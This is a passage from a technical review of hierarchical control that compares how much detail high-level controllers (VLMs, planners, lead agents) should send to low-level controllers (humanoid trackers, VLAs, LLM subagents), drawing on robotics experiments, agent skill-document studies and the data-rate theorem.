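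These corrections came partly from the prompt, although Chen and colleagues present them as the VLM learning from the history of the attempt. The prompt required the VLM to change the level of detail if it had used the same type of command more than once without progress, and it ruled out a second position command straight after a failed one. The VLM still had to notice the failure and find a suitable replacement, but it did not have to work out that it should switch. The rule about switching is missing from the printed prompt for the version without written reasoning, which still averaged 78 per cent, so most of the gain over subtasks does not seem to depend on the rule. The effect of the rule alone is unknown, because that version lacked both the rule and the written reasoning.

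### Leaving parts of the target blank

The level of detail can vary more finely when the high-level controller's signal describes a body's pose. A full pose gives a target for every joint, and the high-level controller can leave out any targets that do not matter. For this to work, the low-level controller must have learned how to move the joints that have no target.

Tessler, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *MaskedMimic*, trained a simulated humanoid to follow targets given in varying detail. They first used reinforcement learning to train a teacher that received the complete target motion, much like the motion trackers used on real humanoids. They then trained a student to reproduce the teacher's actions with random parts of the target hidden. According to NVIDIA's *Unified Whole-Body Control for Physically Simulated Humanoids*, the student might receive as much as every joint in every frame,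 together with a text description and the surrounding scene, or as little as the position of the head a few seconds ahead.

A partial target usually allows many movements. The student deals with this through a latent code *z*, and its training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \pi(a\,|\,s,z)\big] - \alpha\, D_{KL}\big(q(z\,|\,s,g_{full})\,\|\,p(z\,|\,s,g_{part})\big)$$

Here *s* is the state of the body and *a* is the teacher's action. The encoder *q*, the decoder π and the penalty work much as they did in the motor primitives of Merel and colleagues, but the prior *p* is a trained network that learns which codes are plausible given the visible part of the target. After training, the prior replaces the encoder. The more of the target the user specifies, the less the prior fills in from patterns learned from human motion.

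The student's performance depends heavily on how the targets are hidden during training. If each body part were hidden at random, with even odds, in each of five future poses, a given part would be missing from all five only once in 32 times. The student would almost always get some information about each part and would rarely practise following the head alone. Tessler and colleagues therefore often kept the same parts hidden for many steps in a row. In a test of walking to a piece of furniture and sitting on it, the character succeeded in 96.9 per cent of trials with this structured hiding and in none without it.

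The tests in *MaskedMimic* also measured how well the character followed unfamiliar recordings when the signal specified only certain parts of the body.

| Parts specified | Motions completed (%) | Average error in those parts (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole body | 99.1 | 35.1 |
| Pelvis | 98.4 | 33.4 |
| Head and hands | 98.1 | 45.8 |
| Head | 97.9 | 45.6 |
| Hands | 93.4 | 69.6 |
| Feet | 91.8 | 94.3 |

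Which parts the signal specified mattered more than how many. Specifying the pelvis alone worked almost as well as specifying the whole body, and better than specifying both hands or both feet. However, the errors in the table cover only the specified parts. When the signal specified just the head and hands, the body as a whole was 58.1 millimetres from the recording on average, compared with 35.1 when it specified everything. The larger error is acceptable if the other parts don't matter, but not if the aim is to copy a dance.

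Tessler and colleagues also varied the detail during a task. When the character had to follow a path, it normally received targets for the next five steps and one for 0.8 seconds ahead. If it strayed more than 0.4 metres from its target, it received only the distant one, which left it free to choose how to return. They report that looser targets raised the success rate but reduced the user's control. In the sitting task, the character received a walking direction and the text "the person walks normally" until it was two metres from the furniture. After that, it received only the object's type and the corners of a box around the object.

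The researchers wrote the rules for these switches by hand for each task. They suggest that a language model might one day write the rules, but did not test this.

### Partial targets on a real humanoid

*HOVER* (He, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar method to the Unitree H1, a humanoid whose controller sets targets for 19 joints. The signal can specify positions of body parts, joint angles, or the movement of the trunk, including its speed, height and tilt. It can also give the upper and lower body different kinds of target. A robot carrying coffee could receive exact joint angles for its arms, to keep the cup level, and only a speed and direction for its legs.

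During training, one random mask selected the types of target and another hid individual entries. Each item had a 50 per cent chance of remaining visible, and the masks stayed fixed throughout each episode. As in MaskedMimic, a student learned to copy a teacher that received the complete motion.

He and colleagues compared HOVER with specialist controllers, each trained for only one format. In simulation, HOVER beat the specialists on at least 7 of 12 measures in each of four formats taken from earlier work. When only the head and hands were specified, for example, its average position error was 128 millimetres, compared with 149 for the specialist. Both stayed upright in 99.0 per cent of runs. On the real robot, HOVER did better on 11 of 12 measures across 20 standing motions.

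This suggests that a controller can accept many formats without losing accuracy. It does not show that practising many formats improves accuracy, because HOVER had a teacher to copy, while the specialists learned by reinforcement learning without one. The teacher clearly helped, since HOVER was more accurate in all 32 comparisons with a controller trained on the same masked targets by reinforcement learning alone.

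The real robot also coped with sudden changes of format. It kept walking when the signal for its upper body changed from joint angles to positions. When a person controlled it with a headset and the system hid the hand positions, the robot followed the person's head and ignored their waving hands. In these tests, the change of format came from outside the controller, and He and colleagues left automatic switching to future work.

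### What flexibility costs

A steerable low-level controller needs more labels or more varied targets, and it is harder to train. With six body parts, a signal could specify 63 different combinations, before counting different times, texts and objects. Training MaskedMimic's networks took about two weeks on four graphics processors.

Relabelling also cannot add behaviour that the recordings lack. Chen and colleagues say their method would not transfer easily to LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark, because the benchmark's demonstrations of each task are too similar. If the arm approaches a bowl the same way in every demonstration, a new label for that movement does not teach it another approach.

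The biggest drawback of varying the level of detail is that the high-level controller has to predict what the low-level controller will do with each kind of command. Chen and colleagues attribute most of their system's failures to the VLM's poor predictions of the VLA's behavior. Sometimes the VLM gave the correct next step, but the VLA picked up the object it had just put down. A command to move away without grasping would have been better, but the VLM rarely produced one.

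The best level of detail also depends on the high-level controller's abilities. *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026) found that VLMs failed in most trials when they had to specify the gripper's position and angle directly, even with a stronger model and more reasoning. They did much better when they gave a VLA subgoals in words, particularly with the target marked on the image. In other tests, however, the strongest model, Opus, did best without the VLA, using software tools that measured positions in three dimensions. Weaker models still benefited from calling the VLA.

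A high-level controller can learn by trial which commands work. Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, did this without changing the VLA. One VLM described videos of the robot step by step, and a second, smaller VLM learned to produce similar descriptions as commands. A language model then rewrote each sequence of commands in 16 ways, and the researchers ran the robot with each version. They measured the improvement as

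$$\Delta = \text{success rate with the new commands} - \text{success rate with the original instruction}$$

and trained the smaller VLM on the most successful sequences.

More detailed commands can also do harm. Before the trials, the step-by-step commands improved performance in familiar scenes but made it worse than it was with the plain instruction in unfamiliar ones. Jeong and colleagues therefore trained a predictor of Δ and gave the robot the new commands only if the prediction was above a threshold; otherwise it received the original instruction. They set the threshold using test cases in which the new commands had done harm. To avoid using the new commands in more than 10 per cent of such cases, for example, they would choose a threshold that was higher than the predictions for 90 per cent of them.

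In familiar scenes, the complete system outperformed the VLA alone by 24.7 per cent in simulation and 65.0 per cent on a real arm. The limit on harmful commands holds only if new situations resemble the test cases. The predictor also receives only the first image of each attempt, so the system decides once, before the arm moves, whether extra detail is likely to help.

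## Whether more detail improves performance

Few comparisons so far have varied only the signal's level of detail. HAMSTER's tests, for example, compared providing a whole path with providing no help from a VLM. The four positions would predict different results in an experiment that held everything but the level of detail fixed.

Supporters of passing goals should expect success to level off, or even fall, once the signal contains everything the task requires. Supporters of detailed instructions should expect success to keep rising as detail is added, because the low-level controller has less to work out. Supporters of learned codes should expect success to peak at an intermediate level of detail, and training to find that level more reliably than a designer would. If the best level depends on the situation, the ranking of the levels should change with the task or the low-level controller.

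### Household tasks with fine and coarse instructions

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Mini-BEHAVIOR-Gran*, using 20 simulated household tasks such as making tea, boxing up books and cleaning shoes. The agent moves from square to square on a grid and handles objects with simple commands. Each task has 50 versions for training and 10 for testing.

The researchers first wrote a set of very fine rules for each task. The agent can usually fulfil one of these rules with a single action, such as soaking a rag it is already holding. They then merged neighbouring rules into coarser ones, which specify when they apply and what progress should result but omit the steps in between. For example, fetching the rag, soaking it at the sink and wiping a shoe became a single rule to reduce the number of dirty shoes. The high-level controller in this experiment was a program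 that monitored the simulation and gave the agent whichever rule applied at each step, worded as a sentence, so it never made a mistake.

Word counts barely separate these instructions. The fine ones average 41 words and the coarse ones 34, because even a coarse rule has to describe the situation in which it applies. Huang and colleagues instead used width, a measure from automated planning. The width of a rule is the largest number of features that the agent must keep track of at the same time on the best route from the rule's condition to its effect. A feature may be a fact, such as whether the agent is holding the rag, or a number, such as the distance to the sink. The width of an instruction is the width of its widest rule:

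$$w(\mathcal{R}) = \max_{r_i \in \mathcal{R}} w(r_i)$$

The width is 0 if the agent can achieve the effect in one step or none. The task of cleaning two shoes shows how the width grows for longer instructions.

| Stage | What the agent must keep track of | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the rag | distance to the rag | 1 |
| Carry the rag to the sink | rag in hand, distance to the sink | 2 |
| Soak the rag | rag in hand, position at the sink, tap on | 3 |
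| Clean the first shoe | rag in hand, rag wet, distance to the shoe | 3 |
| Clean the second shoe | rag in hand, rag wet, first shoe clean, distance to the second shoe | 4 |
| Put the rag on the floor | both shoes clean, rag in hand | 3 |

An instruction to walk to the rag has width 1, and one to do the whole job has width 4. With *k* shoes, the whole job has width *k* + 2, so five shoes would raise it to 7. Width therefore measures how much coordination an instruction leaves to the agent.

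Wider instructions correlated with lower success in both short and long tasks. The correlation averaged 0.22 in magnitude, compared with less than 0.08 for the length of the text and for the number of objects it mentioned. Width was the most consistent of the measures tested, but a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in success.

Huang and colleagues then sorted each task's instructions by width into fine, medium and coarse groups and trained separate VLAs on each group. They built the VLAs on a seven-billion-parameter model, using three different methods of producing actions. When they tested each VLA on the kind of instruction it had learned from, success with all three methods was high for fine instructions, lowest for medium ones, and higher again for coarse ones.

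The coarse instructions did not do worst, so more detail did not always help. The level of detail still affected performance, because the medium instructions did not match the others.

### Why coarse instructions did well

Huang and colleagues explain the recovery at the coarse end by how easily an agent can guess the instruction from the image. A coarse instruction *c* covers several fine instructions *l*, so its probability given the image *v* is the sum of theirs:

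$$P(c\,|\,v) = \sum_{l\ \text{covered by}\ c} P(l\,|\,v)$$

Suppose that, given only the image, the next fine instruction is equally likely to be to walk to the rag, pick it up or carry it to the sink. An agent that guesses the instruction without reading the text will be wrong two times out of three. If one coarse instruction covers all three steps, the guess is always right, so the agent can ignore the text during training without doing any worse.

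To check this, the researchers trained a separate VLM to predict the instruction from the image. Its average cross-entropy error was 0.078 for fine instructions, 0.063 for medium and 0.047 for coarse. When the researchers removed the instructions during testing, success fell by 36.3 percentage points for agents trained on fine instructions and by 20.0 points for those trained on coarse ones. When the coarse-trained agents received only the overall goal, they succeeded in 15.6 per cent of trials, hardly better than the 12.8 per cent with no text.

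On this account, the fine-trained agents did well because their instructions were both informative and easy to carry out, while the coarse-trained agents relied mainly on the images. Medium instructions did worst because they were harder to carry out than fine ones and harder to guess than coarse ones. The coarse instructions would then be nearly redundant, whereas Merel and colleagues warned about the low-level controller becoming redundant.

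The removal tests don't quite support such a strong conclusion. The coarse-trained agents lost 20.0 points and still succeeded in 12.8 per cent of trials, so they must have started at about 33 per cent and lost roughly three-fifths of their successes. They evidently used the text, though less than the fine-trained agents did. Part of each loss may also have occurred because the agents had never gone without instructions in training. The researchers also looked inside the networks and found a clear shift of attention from text to images in only one of the three types of VLA, although all three produced the U shape. They describe this evidence as supplementary.

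If agents ignore instructions they can guess, training them on more varied instructions should make the text harder to ignore. Huang and colleagues therefore trained further agents on mixtures of the three groups of instructions. One mixture contained equal parts of each group, and the others contained three parts of one group to one part of each of the remaining two. The table gives success rates, in per cent, on test instructions of different widths.

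| Training instructions | Width 0 | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine only | 34.9 | 16.9 | 10.8 | 1.0 |
| Medium only | 12.2 | 22.0 | 11.7 | 0.0 |
| Coarse only | 26.3 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 22.9 |
| Equal parts | 42.7 | 38.4 | 40.8 | 28.6 |
| Mostly fine | 50.2 | 53.3 | 48.8 | 34.3 |
| Mostly medium | 44.7 | 43.5 | 45.8 | 29.5 |
| Mostly coarse | 55.7 | 52.2 | 50.8 | 37.1 |

Agents trained on any mixture outperformed those trained on any single level at every width shown. They also lost more performance when the text was removed, as the explanation predicts. The researchers recommend the mostly fine mixture because its agents made good use of the text, although the mostly coarse one had slightly higher success at three of the four widths. Steerable Policies, whose VLA learned from several styles of command, also suggests that training on a mixture helps.

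The table also shows that the detail of the test instructions mattered little after mixed training. Agents trained mostly on fine instructions scored between 48.8 and 53.3 per cent at widths 0, 1 and 2. They did worse at width 3, but only ten of the tasks have instructions that wide, so some of the drop may be due to the tasks. The U shape therefore seems to depend largely on training each agent at a single level of detail.

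Agents trained only on coarse instructions could follow fine ones fairly well, but agents trained only on fine instructions almost never succeeded at width 3. When agents failed, those given narrow instructions in long tasks tended to undo their earlier progress, and those given wide instructions tended to get stuck.

These are grid worlds with discrete actions, so the agents never had to grasp a slippery object or keep their balance. Huang and colleagues chose this setting to separate the effects of language from those of motor control. Finer instructions divide the task into smaller subgoals but don't prescribe a path or a pose, so the experiment can't show whether a humanoid needs a reference motion.

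### Fine control and fast learning

The instructions in Mini-BEHAVIOR-Gran came from a program that always had the right rule. Most high-level controllers have to learn what to send, and a more detailed signal gives them more to learn. *Hierarchical Skills for Efficient Exploration* (Gehring, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2021) measured this added difficulty with a simulated two-legged robot.

The researchers described the robot's position by five features: how far forward it was, its height, the tilt of its torso, and the position of each foot. A signal could set a target for any combination of these, which gives 2⁵ − 1 = 31 formats. They trained one low-level network to follow all 31 in an empty world, rewarding it at each step for getting closer to the target. For each of seven new tasks, they trained high-level policies, each of which sent targets in one fixed format. In most of the tasks,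 the robot earned a reward only when it passed an obstacle or scored with a ball, so the high-level policy had to find useful behaviour largely by trial and error.

No format was best for every task. Targets for the torso alone worked well on most tasks, but poorly when the robot had to cross gaps or kick a ball into a goal. Kicking required control of the feet. Targets for all five features allowed some progress on every task, but a more limited format usually did better.

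Gehring and colleagues also built HSD-3, a system in which an additional policy chose the format during the task. On a staircase, HSD-3 mainly controlled the torso on the way up and set targets for the right foot on the way down. The table gives the average final scores over nine runs.

| Task | All five features | Best fixed format for the task | Format chosen during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
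| Hurdles | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.3 |
| Limbo bars | 11.0 | 12.2 | 11.7 |
| Hurdles and limbo bars | 10.8 | 12.7 | 11.8 |
| Stairs | 15.2 | 16.2 | 17.2 |
| Gaps | 14.5 | 14.0 | 15.1 |
| Kicking a ball into a goal | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Balancing a pole | 789.5 | 868.2 | 876.0 |

Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The advantage of choosing the format is clearest on the stairs and in the kicking task, where the most detailed format earned no reward in five of its nine runs. Finding the best fixed format required training a policy with each of the 31 formats on every task, which HSD-3 did not need.

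The experiment supports varying the level of detail, and it shows that detailed instructions can slow learning even when the low-level controller follows them well. The low-level network was the same in every column, so the slowdown came from having to find good targets. It would matter less if the high-level controller already had a good plan.

### Language models that direct other language models

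The detail of the signal is much easier to study now that language models direct other language models. The signal is ordinary text, so researchers can rewrite it at any level of detail without retraining any model. An agent here is a language model that uses tools such as a web browser or a command line and chooses its next step based on the results. Its manager may be a person or another model.

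Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes an early commercial example from 2025. A lead agent divides a question among subagents, which search the web and return their findings. At first the lead agent wrote short briefs such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

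Anthropic's developers concluded that every subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. From these, the subagent learns what the lead agent requires and what the other subagents are doing, which it could not find out by searching. The instructions do not set the order of the searches. The developers say they preferred good heuristics to rigid rules, partly because the next step in research often depends on what the last one found. They did prescribe how much effort to spend, from a single agent making 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact to more than ten subagents for complex research.

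The system scored 90.2 per cent higher than a single agent on Anthropic's own research test. It also used about 15 times as many tokens (units of text a model processes) as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about 4 times as many. The gain is for the whole system, and much of it may come from the extra processing. On a separate web-search test, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. The account is good evidence that vague briefs caused particular failures, but it doesn't measure how much the better briefs contributed to the gain.

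### The same advice in four forms

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents*, came closest to changing only the level of detail. They studied skill documents, which are reusable written instructions that an agent can consult while it works. They used 30 tasks in fields such as finance, manufacturing and software, taken from the larger set in *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Each task came with documents written by experts.

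Xu and Wu listed the essential content of each document and used the list to write four new versions. One gave principles and decision rules. Another described a procedure, and a third added a worked example to the procedure. The most detailed was a checklist with concrete steps and instructions for recovering from errors. They ran two models five times on each task with each new version, with the original documents, and with no document, for 1,800 runs in total.

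| Document given to the agent | GPT-5.5: tasks passed (%) | DeepSeek V4-Flash: tasks passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 26.0 |
| Original | 67.3 | 50.7 |
| Principles | 58.0 | 52.0 |
| Procedure | 61.3 | 44.0 |
| Procedure with an example | 62.0 | 45.3 |
| Checklist | 58.7 | 45.3 |

Having any document raised success by 18 to 36 percentage points. The form of the document made much less difference. Success with the checklist was 0.7 points higher than with the principles for GPT-5.5 and 6.7 points lower for DeepSeek, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals for both differences included zero. Adding an example raised success by about one point.

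This is evidence against a large benefit from spelling out the steps, at least for these models. A modest effect in either direction is still possible, because with 30 tasks the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 8 to 16 points. The versions also differed in length and emphasis. With GPT-5.5, all four versions did worse than the original documents, perhaps because the rewriting lost useful cues such as the order of the advice.

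### Useful facts and prescribed steps

Since the four versions shared the same essential content, the results suggest a distinction between information the agent lacks and steps it could have worked out. The full SkillsBench study supports this distinction. Li and colleagues gave 87 tasks to 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. Expert documents raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics and operations research, where the models' training had probably covered more of the content.

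Longer documents were less useful. Short and standard-length documents raised success by 19.0 and 21.5 points, detailed ones by 14.5, and comprehensive ones by 0.7. This comparison is weaker than Xu and Wu's because the documents accompanied different tasks, and the tasks with the longest documents may have been harder to help with.

The records of individual runs are more informative. In the ten tasks where documents helped most, the documents supplied things such as working scripts, the quirks of a data source, or the exact file format the test required. On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with the documents. Some documents prescribed a needlessly elaborate procedure or steered the agent away from a better method it would have used by default. Others recommended software the agent could not debug. Li and colleagues suggest that documents should state when a procedure applies and offer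 a simpler fallback.

Another test comes from the files, often called AGENTS.md, that many software projects include to give programming agents a description of the code and instructions for working on it. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 300 tasks from well-known projects that had no such file and 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written one. It compared the agents' performance with no file, with a file written by a model, and, in the second set, with the developers' own file.

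Compared with having no file, files written by models lowered success by 0.5 points in the first set and 2 points in the second, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences was statistically significant. Both kinds of file clearly raised the average cost of a task, by 20 and 23 per cent in the two sets for those written by models and by up to 19 per cent for the developers' files.

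The agents did act on the files. When a file mentioned the package manager uv, they used it an average of 1.6 times per task, and they almost never used it otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the project's files. But overviews of the code did not help them reach the relevant files any sooner, presumably because they could find those files on their own. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only requirements that the agent could not get from the project's existing documentation, such as unusual conventions. Their measure of success, passing tests, may understate the value of such requirements, because code can pass every test and still break a project's conventions.

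*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also detected no improvement in correctness, although it could rule out only gains larger than about 10 to 15 points. Supplying the file's content selectively did reduce how often agents needlessly ran the full test suite. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that this experiment covered 17 tasks and 288 runs, and argues that a short project-specific command may save more resources than it uses by preventing failed attempts.

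Prohibitions may be an efficient kind of detail. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) cites an experiment in which the only individual rules that improved performance were explicit prohibitions. A prohibition excludes one mistake and leaves every other method open. The same experiment found that randomly chosen rules worked about as well as rules selected by people, so the content of most rules can't have mattered much.

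### Strong and weak workers

A weak worker has more to gain from guidance than a strong one, but may also be less able to use it. Both effects appear in SkillsBench. The weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, improved only from 16.0 to 20.1 per cent. GLM 5.1, a mid-strength model on these tasks, improved from 32.7 to 58.4 per cent. GPT-5.5 improved from 51.5 to 67.3 per cent, closing about a third of its gap to a perfect score.

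Those figures compare guidance with no guidance. When Xu and Wu compared levels of detail, DeepSeek, the weaker of their two models, did best with principles. This goes against the common intuition that weaker workers need more explicit steps, although the difference could be due to chance.

*Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues, 2026) varied both the planner and the worker. The researchers began with 158 web tasks that five models had failed in all 25 attempts without a separate plan. One model wrote a plan from the task and the first screenshot, and another had up to 30 actions to carry it out. The plan could be a sequence of subgoals, a checklist of requirements, pseudocode (an outline written like a computer program) or a narrative. The researchers tried every pairing of three models and ran each task five times.

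The best format depended on the worker. When Qwen 2.5-VL carried out plans from three models, it completed 8, 12 and 9 of the 158 tasks at least once with checklists, and 4, 8 and 5 with sequences of subgoals. When Gemini 2.5 Flash carried out plans by GPT-4.1 mini, subgoals worked best, with 17 tasks completed at least once compared with 14 for checklists. These differences are a few tasks each. The results support matching the format to the worker, but they do not show how much detail each worker needs, because the formats differed in order and style as well as detail.

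Steps can help only if the worker follows them. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) compared agents that wrote a plan but were not held to it with a system that sent each plan to an executor designed for that type of plan. With the executors, success rose from 48 to 92 per cent on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and from 36 to 44 per cent on a set of real software faults. When an experiment shows no benefit from a detailed plan, researchers therefore need to check whether the worker followed it, as Gloaguen and colleagues did.

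The manager's ability matters as much as the worker's. In *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (2026), a weak model solved 44 per cent of 50 programming tasks alone and 42 per cent when another weak model directed it, a difference of one task. The manager's plans looked plausible but named files that did not exist or missed the cause of the fault, and the worker followed them faithfully. Even stronger managers tended to give either too much detail, telling the worker which lines of a file to read, or too little, with a brief as vague as "fix the bug". The study recommends telling the worker what to fix, where and why, and leaving the execution to it.

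People may also give too much detail. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) describes users who think AI follows instructions literally and has little grasp of context, so they over-specify and micromanage, leaving it less room to contribute than they give human colleagues.

Models also have trouble writing general guidance. When three agents in SkillsBench wrote their own skill documents before starting, their success rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no documents. Sometimes the agents never opened their documents, and sometimes the documents contained errors stated with confidence. In *SkillAxe*, Gautam, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2026) found no measurable gain from documents written by models. They then had the models diagnose and revise the documents, checking among other things whether agents had followed them. The revisions closed 47 to 67 per cent of the gap to documents written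 by people.

Good guidance also helps only if it reaches the worker when it is relevant. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that skill documents helped less when agents had to search a large collection for them. The agents often failed to load useful documents, and the ones they loaded often lacked the precise information the task required. With better retrieval and a step that refined the documents, Claude Opus 4.6's score on a general test of command-line work rose from 57.7 to 65.5 per cent.

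### An experiment that would separate the positions

None of these experiments varied useful facts and prescribed steps independently. Researchers could do so by turning a correct plan for each task into four messages. One would state only the goal. The others would add facts that the worker could not easily discover, the steps of the plan, or both. Researchers would add neutral text to the shorter messages to make all four the same length. For the robot carrying coffee, the useful fact might be that the cup is full, and the steps might be a path and a walking speed.

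The same worker would receive all four kinds of message at the same intervals, after equal practice with each. If *S* is the success rate, the value of the steps to a worker that already has the facts is

$$\Delta_{steps} = S(\text{goal, facts and steps}) - S(\text{goal and facts})$$

The researchers would repeat the test with a weaker worker, with plans containing a known error, and with disturbances that occur after the message is sent. They would also record the cost of every run and check whether the worker followed the steps.

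If passing goals is the best policy, Δ should be zero or negative for any competent worker, and clearly negative after errors and disturbances. If detailed instructions are better, Δ should be positive even for strong workers. If the sign of Δ changes between tasks or workers, the high-level controller should vary how much detail it gives. A fifth condition could use a learned code, trained with the same worker and limited to the same amount of information. If training finds better signals than designers do, the learned code should outperform all four written messages.

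The experiment would have to be large, because the smallest difference that a test can detect shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks. A study like Xu and Wu's would need about 480 tasks to detect differences of 2 to 4 points. Attempting each task five times with every combination of four messages and two workers would take 19,200 runs, before any errors or disturbances are added. Language-model agents and simulated robots could complete that many, but a real robot that took five minutes per attempt would have to run continuously for more than two months.

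## How often the signal must be renewed

The experiment proposed above would send every message at the same intervals, but in practice a high-level controller also has to decide when to send the next one. Gao and colleagues point out that a robot's body and surroundings keep changing while it senses and computes, so even a well-chosen target may be out of date before the robot acts on it.

Precise instructions go out of date sooner. Suppose the robot has to hand its coffee to a person who is moving down the corridor at 10 centimetres a second. An instruction to stop within half a metre of the person's current position stays valid for five seconds. A cup position that must be accurate to within two centimetres stays valid for a fifth of a second. The goal "take it to the person in the red coat" stays valid as long as the low-level controller can find the coat. Detailed instructions therefore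 require more communication, because each message is longer and the robot needs a new one sooner.

### The data-rate theorem

Steady drift is a mild problem. In an unstable system, such as a pole balanced on end, an error grows in proportion to its size. Let *x* be the error, *u* the correction and *d* a small disturbance:

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t - u_t + d_t$$

If *a* is greater than 1 or less than −1, the error grows unless something corrects it. Suppose the high-level controller measures the error, while the low-level controller has no sensors and depends entirely on messages. The data-rate theorem gives the minimum amount of information that these messages must carry per step:

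$$R > \log_2 |a|$$

A message of *R* bits picks out one of 2<sup>*R*</sup> possibilities. If the low-level controller can only place the error within a range of width *w*, the message can narrow that range to *w*/2<sup>*R*</sup>. The next step multiplies the width by |*a*|, giving |*a*|*w*/2<sup>*R*</sup>, so the range shrinks overall only if 2<sup>*R*</sup> is larger than |*a*|.

A body's error can have several independent components, each multiplied at every step by its own factor, called an eigenvalue. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) gives the general form of the theorem, in which the rate must exceed the sum of the base-2 logarithms of the unstable eigenvalues. Eigenvalues of 2, 4 and 0.5 would require more than 1 + 2 = 3 bits per step, since the third component shrinks without correction.

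When *a* = 2, the threshold is one bit. If the error starts between −1 and 1, its range has a width of 2. A one-bit message can indicate which half of the range the error is in, which narrows the width to 1. The error then doubles, which restores the width to 2, and a disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1 adds another 0.2. The range widens by 0.2 at every step, so one bit is not enough. With three possible messages, each step reduces the width to two-thirds and then adds 0.2, so the width settles at 0.6.

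| Possible messages | Bits per step | Largest error in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | no limit |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.13 |
| unlimited | unlimited | 0.1 |

Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) proved in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* that the smallest sufficient number of possible messages is *a* rounded down, plus one, even if the disturbances have no fixed maximum. When *a* = 2, that number is three, but because the theorem's threshold is an average, the high-level controller could also alternate between two and three possible messages, which takes about 1.3 bits per step.

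After the first few bits, more detail hardly reduces the error, because no message can describe a disturbance that has not happened yet. Delay is much more damaging. If the low-level controller receives the exact error but *D* steps late, the largest error is

$$0.1\,(2^{D+1} - 1)$$

That is 0.3 for a delay of one step, 1.5 for three and 6.3 for five, however detailed the message. Sending messages less often has the same drawback. One message every ten steps would need more than ten bits, enough to distinguish over 1,024 possibilities, and the error could still exceed 100 before the next message arrived.

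If a humanoid robot falls like a pole with all its mass a metre above the ankles, its lean doubles about every 0.22 seconds. By the theorem, keeping it upright takes only about 4.5 bits a second, a tiny fraction of what a stream of joint torques carries. But if a correction arrives one second late, the lean will have grown 23-fold.

### A low-level controller with its own sensor

Now give the low-level controller a sensor, and let it apply a correction of 1.5 times the error at every step. The error becomes

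$$x_{t+1} = 2x_t - 1.5x_t + d_t = 0.5x_t + d_t$$

The multiplier is now 0.5, which has a negative logarithm, so the system stays stable without any messages from the high-level controller, and the error settles below 0.2. The theorem still applies, but the information now comes from the low-level controller's own sensor. The high-level controller only has to send changes of target. Choosing one of 16 rooms once a minute takes four bits a minute.

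Poor local feedback gives only part of this benefit. If the low-level controller corrected 0.8 times the error, the multiplier would be 1.2, and the high-level controller would still have to supply more than 0.26 bits per step.

This is an argument for fast feedback at the lower level, which is not quite the same as an argument for abstract goals. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (Matni, Ames and Doyle, 2024) describes plan-and-track control in aircraft, which combines local feedback with a detailed signal. The guidance layer issues its trajectory fairly slowly, while the control layer works fast enough to keep the unstable aircraft close to it. At that speed, the control layer only has time for simple rules. The trajectory can be as detailed as the designers like, because the aircraft's stability does not depend on when the next one arrives.

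*Feedback Can Reduce the Specification Complexity of Motor Programs* (Egerstedt and Brockett, 2003) showed that local feedback can also shorten the instructions for a task, by a factor that depends on how rich the feedback is. In *Some Complexity Aspects of the Control of Mobile Robots* (Egerstedt, 2002), that factor depends on the size of the whole set of possible states relative to the set in which the feedback works. It can therefore be worthwhile to guide a robot through a series of landmarks, each close enough for the robot to reach using local feedback.

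The navigation system *ABot-N1* (2026) works similarly. Its slow model marks a destination as a point in the camera image, and its fast model keeps tracking that point as the view changes, until the slow model provides another.

### Combining fast, coarse control with slow, accurate control

Some disturbances come without warning, and others are visible well in advance. Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures*, used this difference to explain why nervous systems combine fast, inaccurate reflexes with slow, accurate planning. Their model follows a mountain biker's sideways distance from the centre of a trail. An error in this model persists but does not multiply, so *a* = 1. If no disturbance is larger than 1, the worst error is at least

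$$\max(0, T) + \frac{1}{2^R - 1}$$

where *T* is the delay minus any advance warning, in time steps, and *R* is the number of bits that the controller can use per step. The first term is the cost of reacting late, and the second is the cost of reacting coarsely.

A nerve of a given thickness can contain a few thick fibres, which are fast, or many thin ones, which are slower but carry more information. Nakahira and colleagues describe this trade-off as *R* = λ*T*<sub>s</sub>, where *R* is the rate at which the nerve carries information, *T*<sub>s</sub> is the signalling delay, and λ depends on how much space and energy the nerve uses. A rider feels a bump only after hitting it, so any delay adds to the error, and a fast, coarse reflex works best. Because the rider can see a bend in advance, delay in the planning loop adds no error as long as it is shorter than the warning, so that loop can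 be slow and precise.

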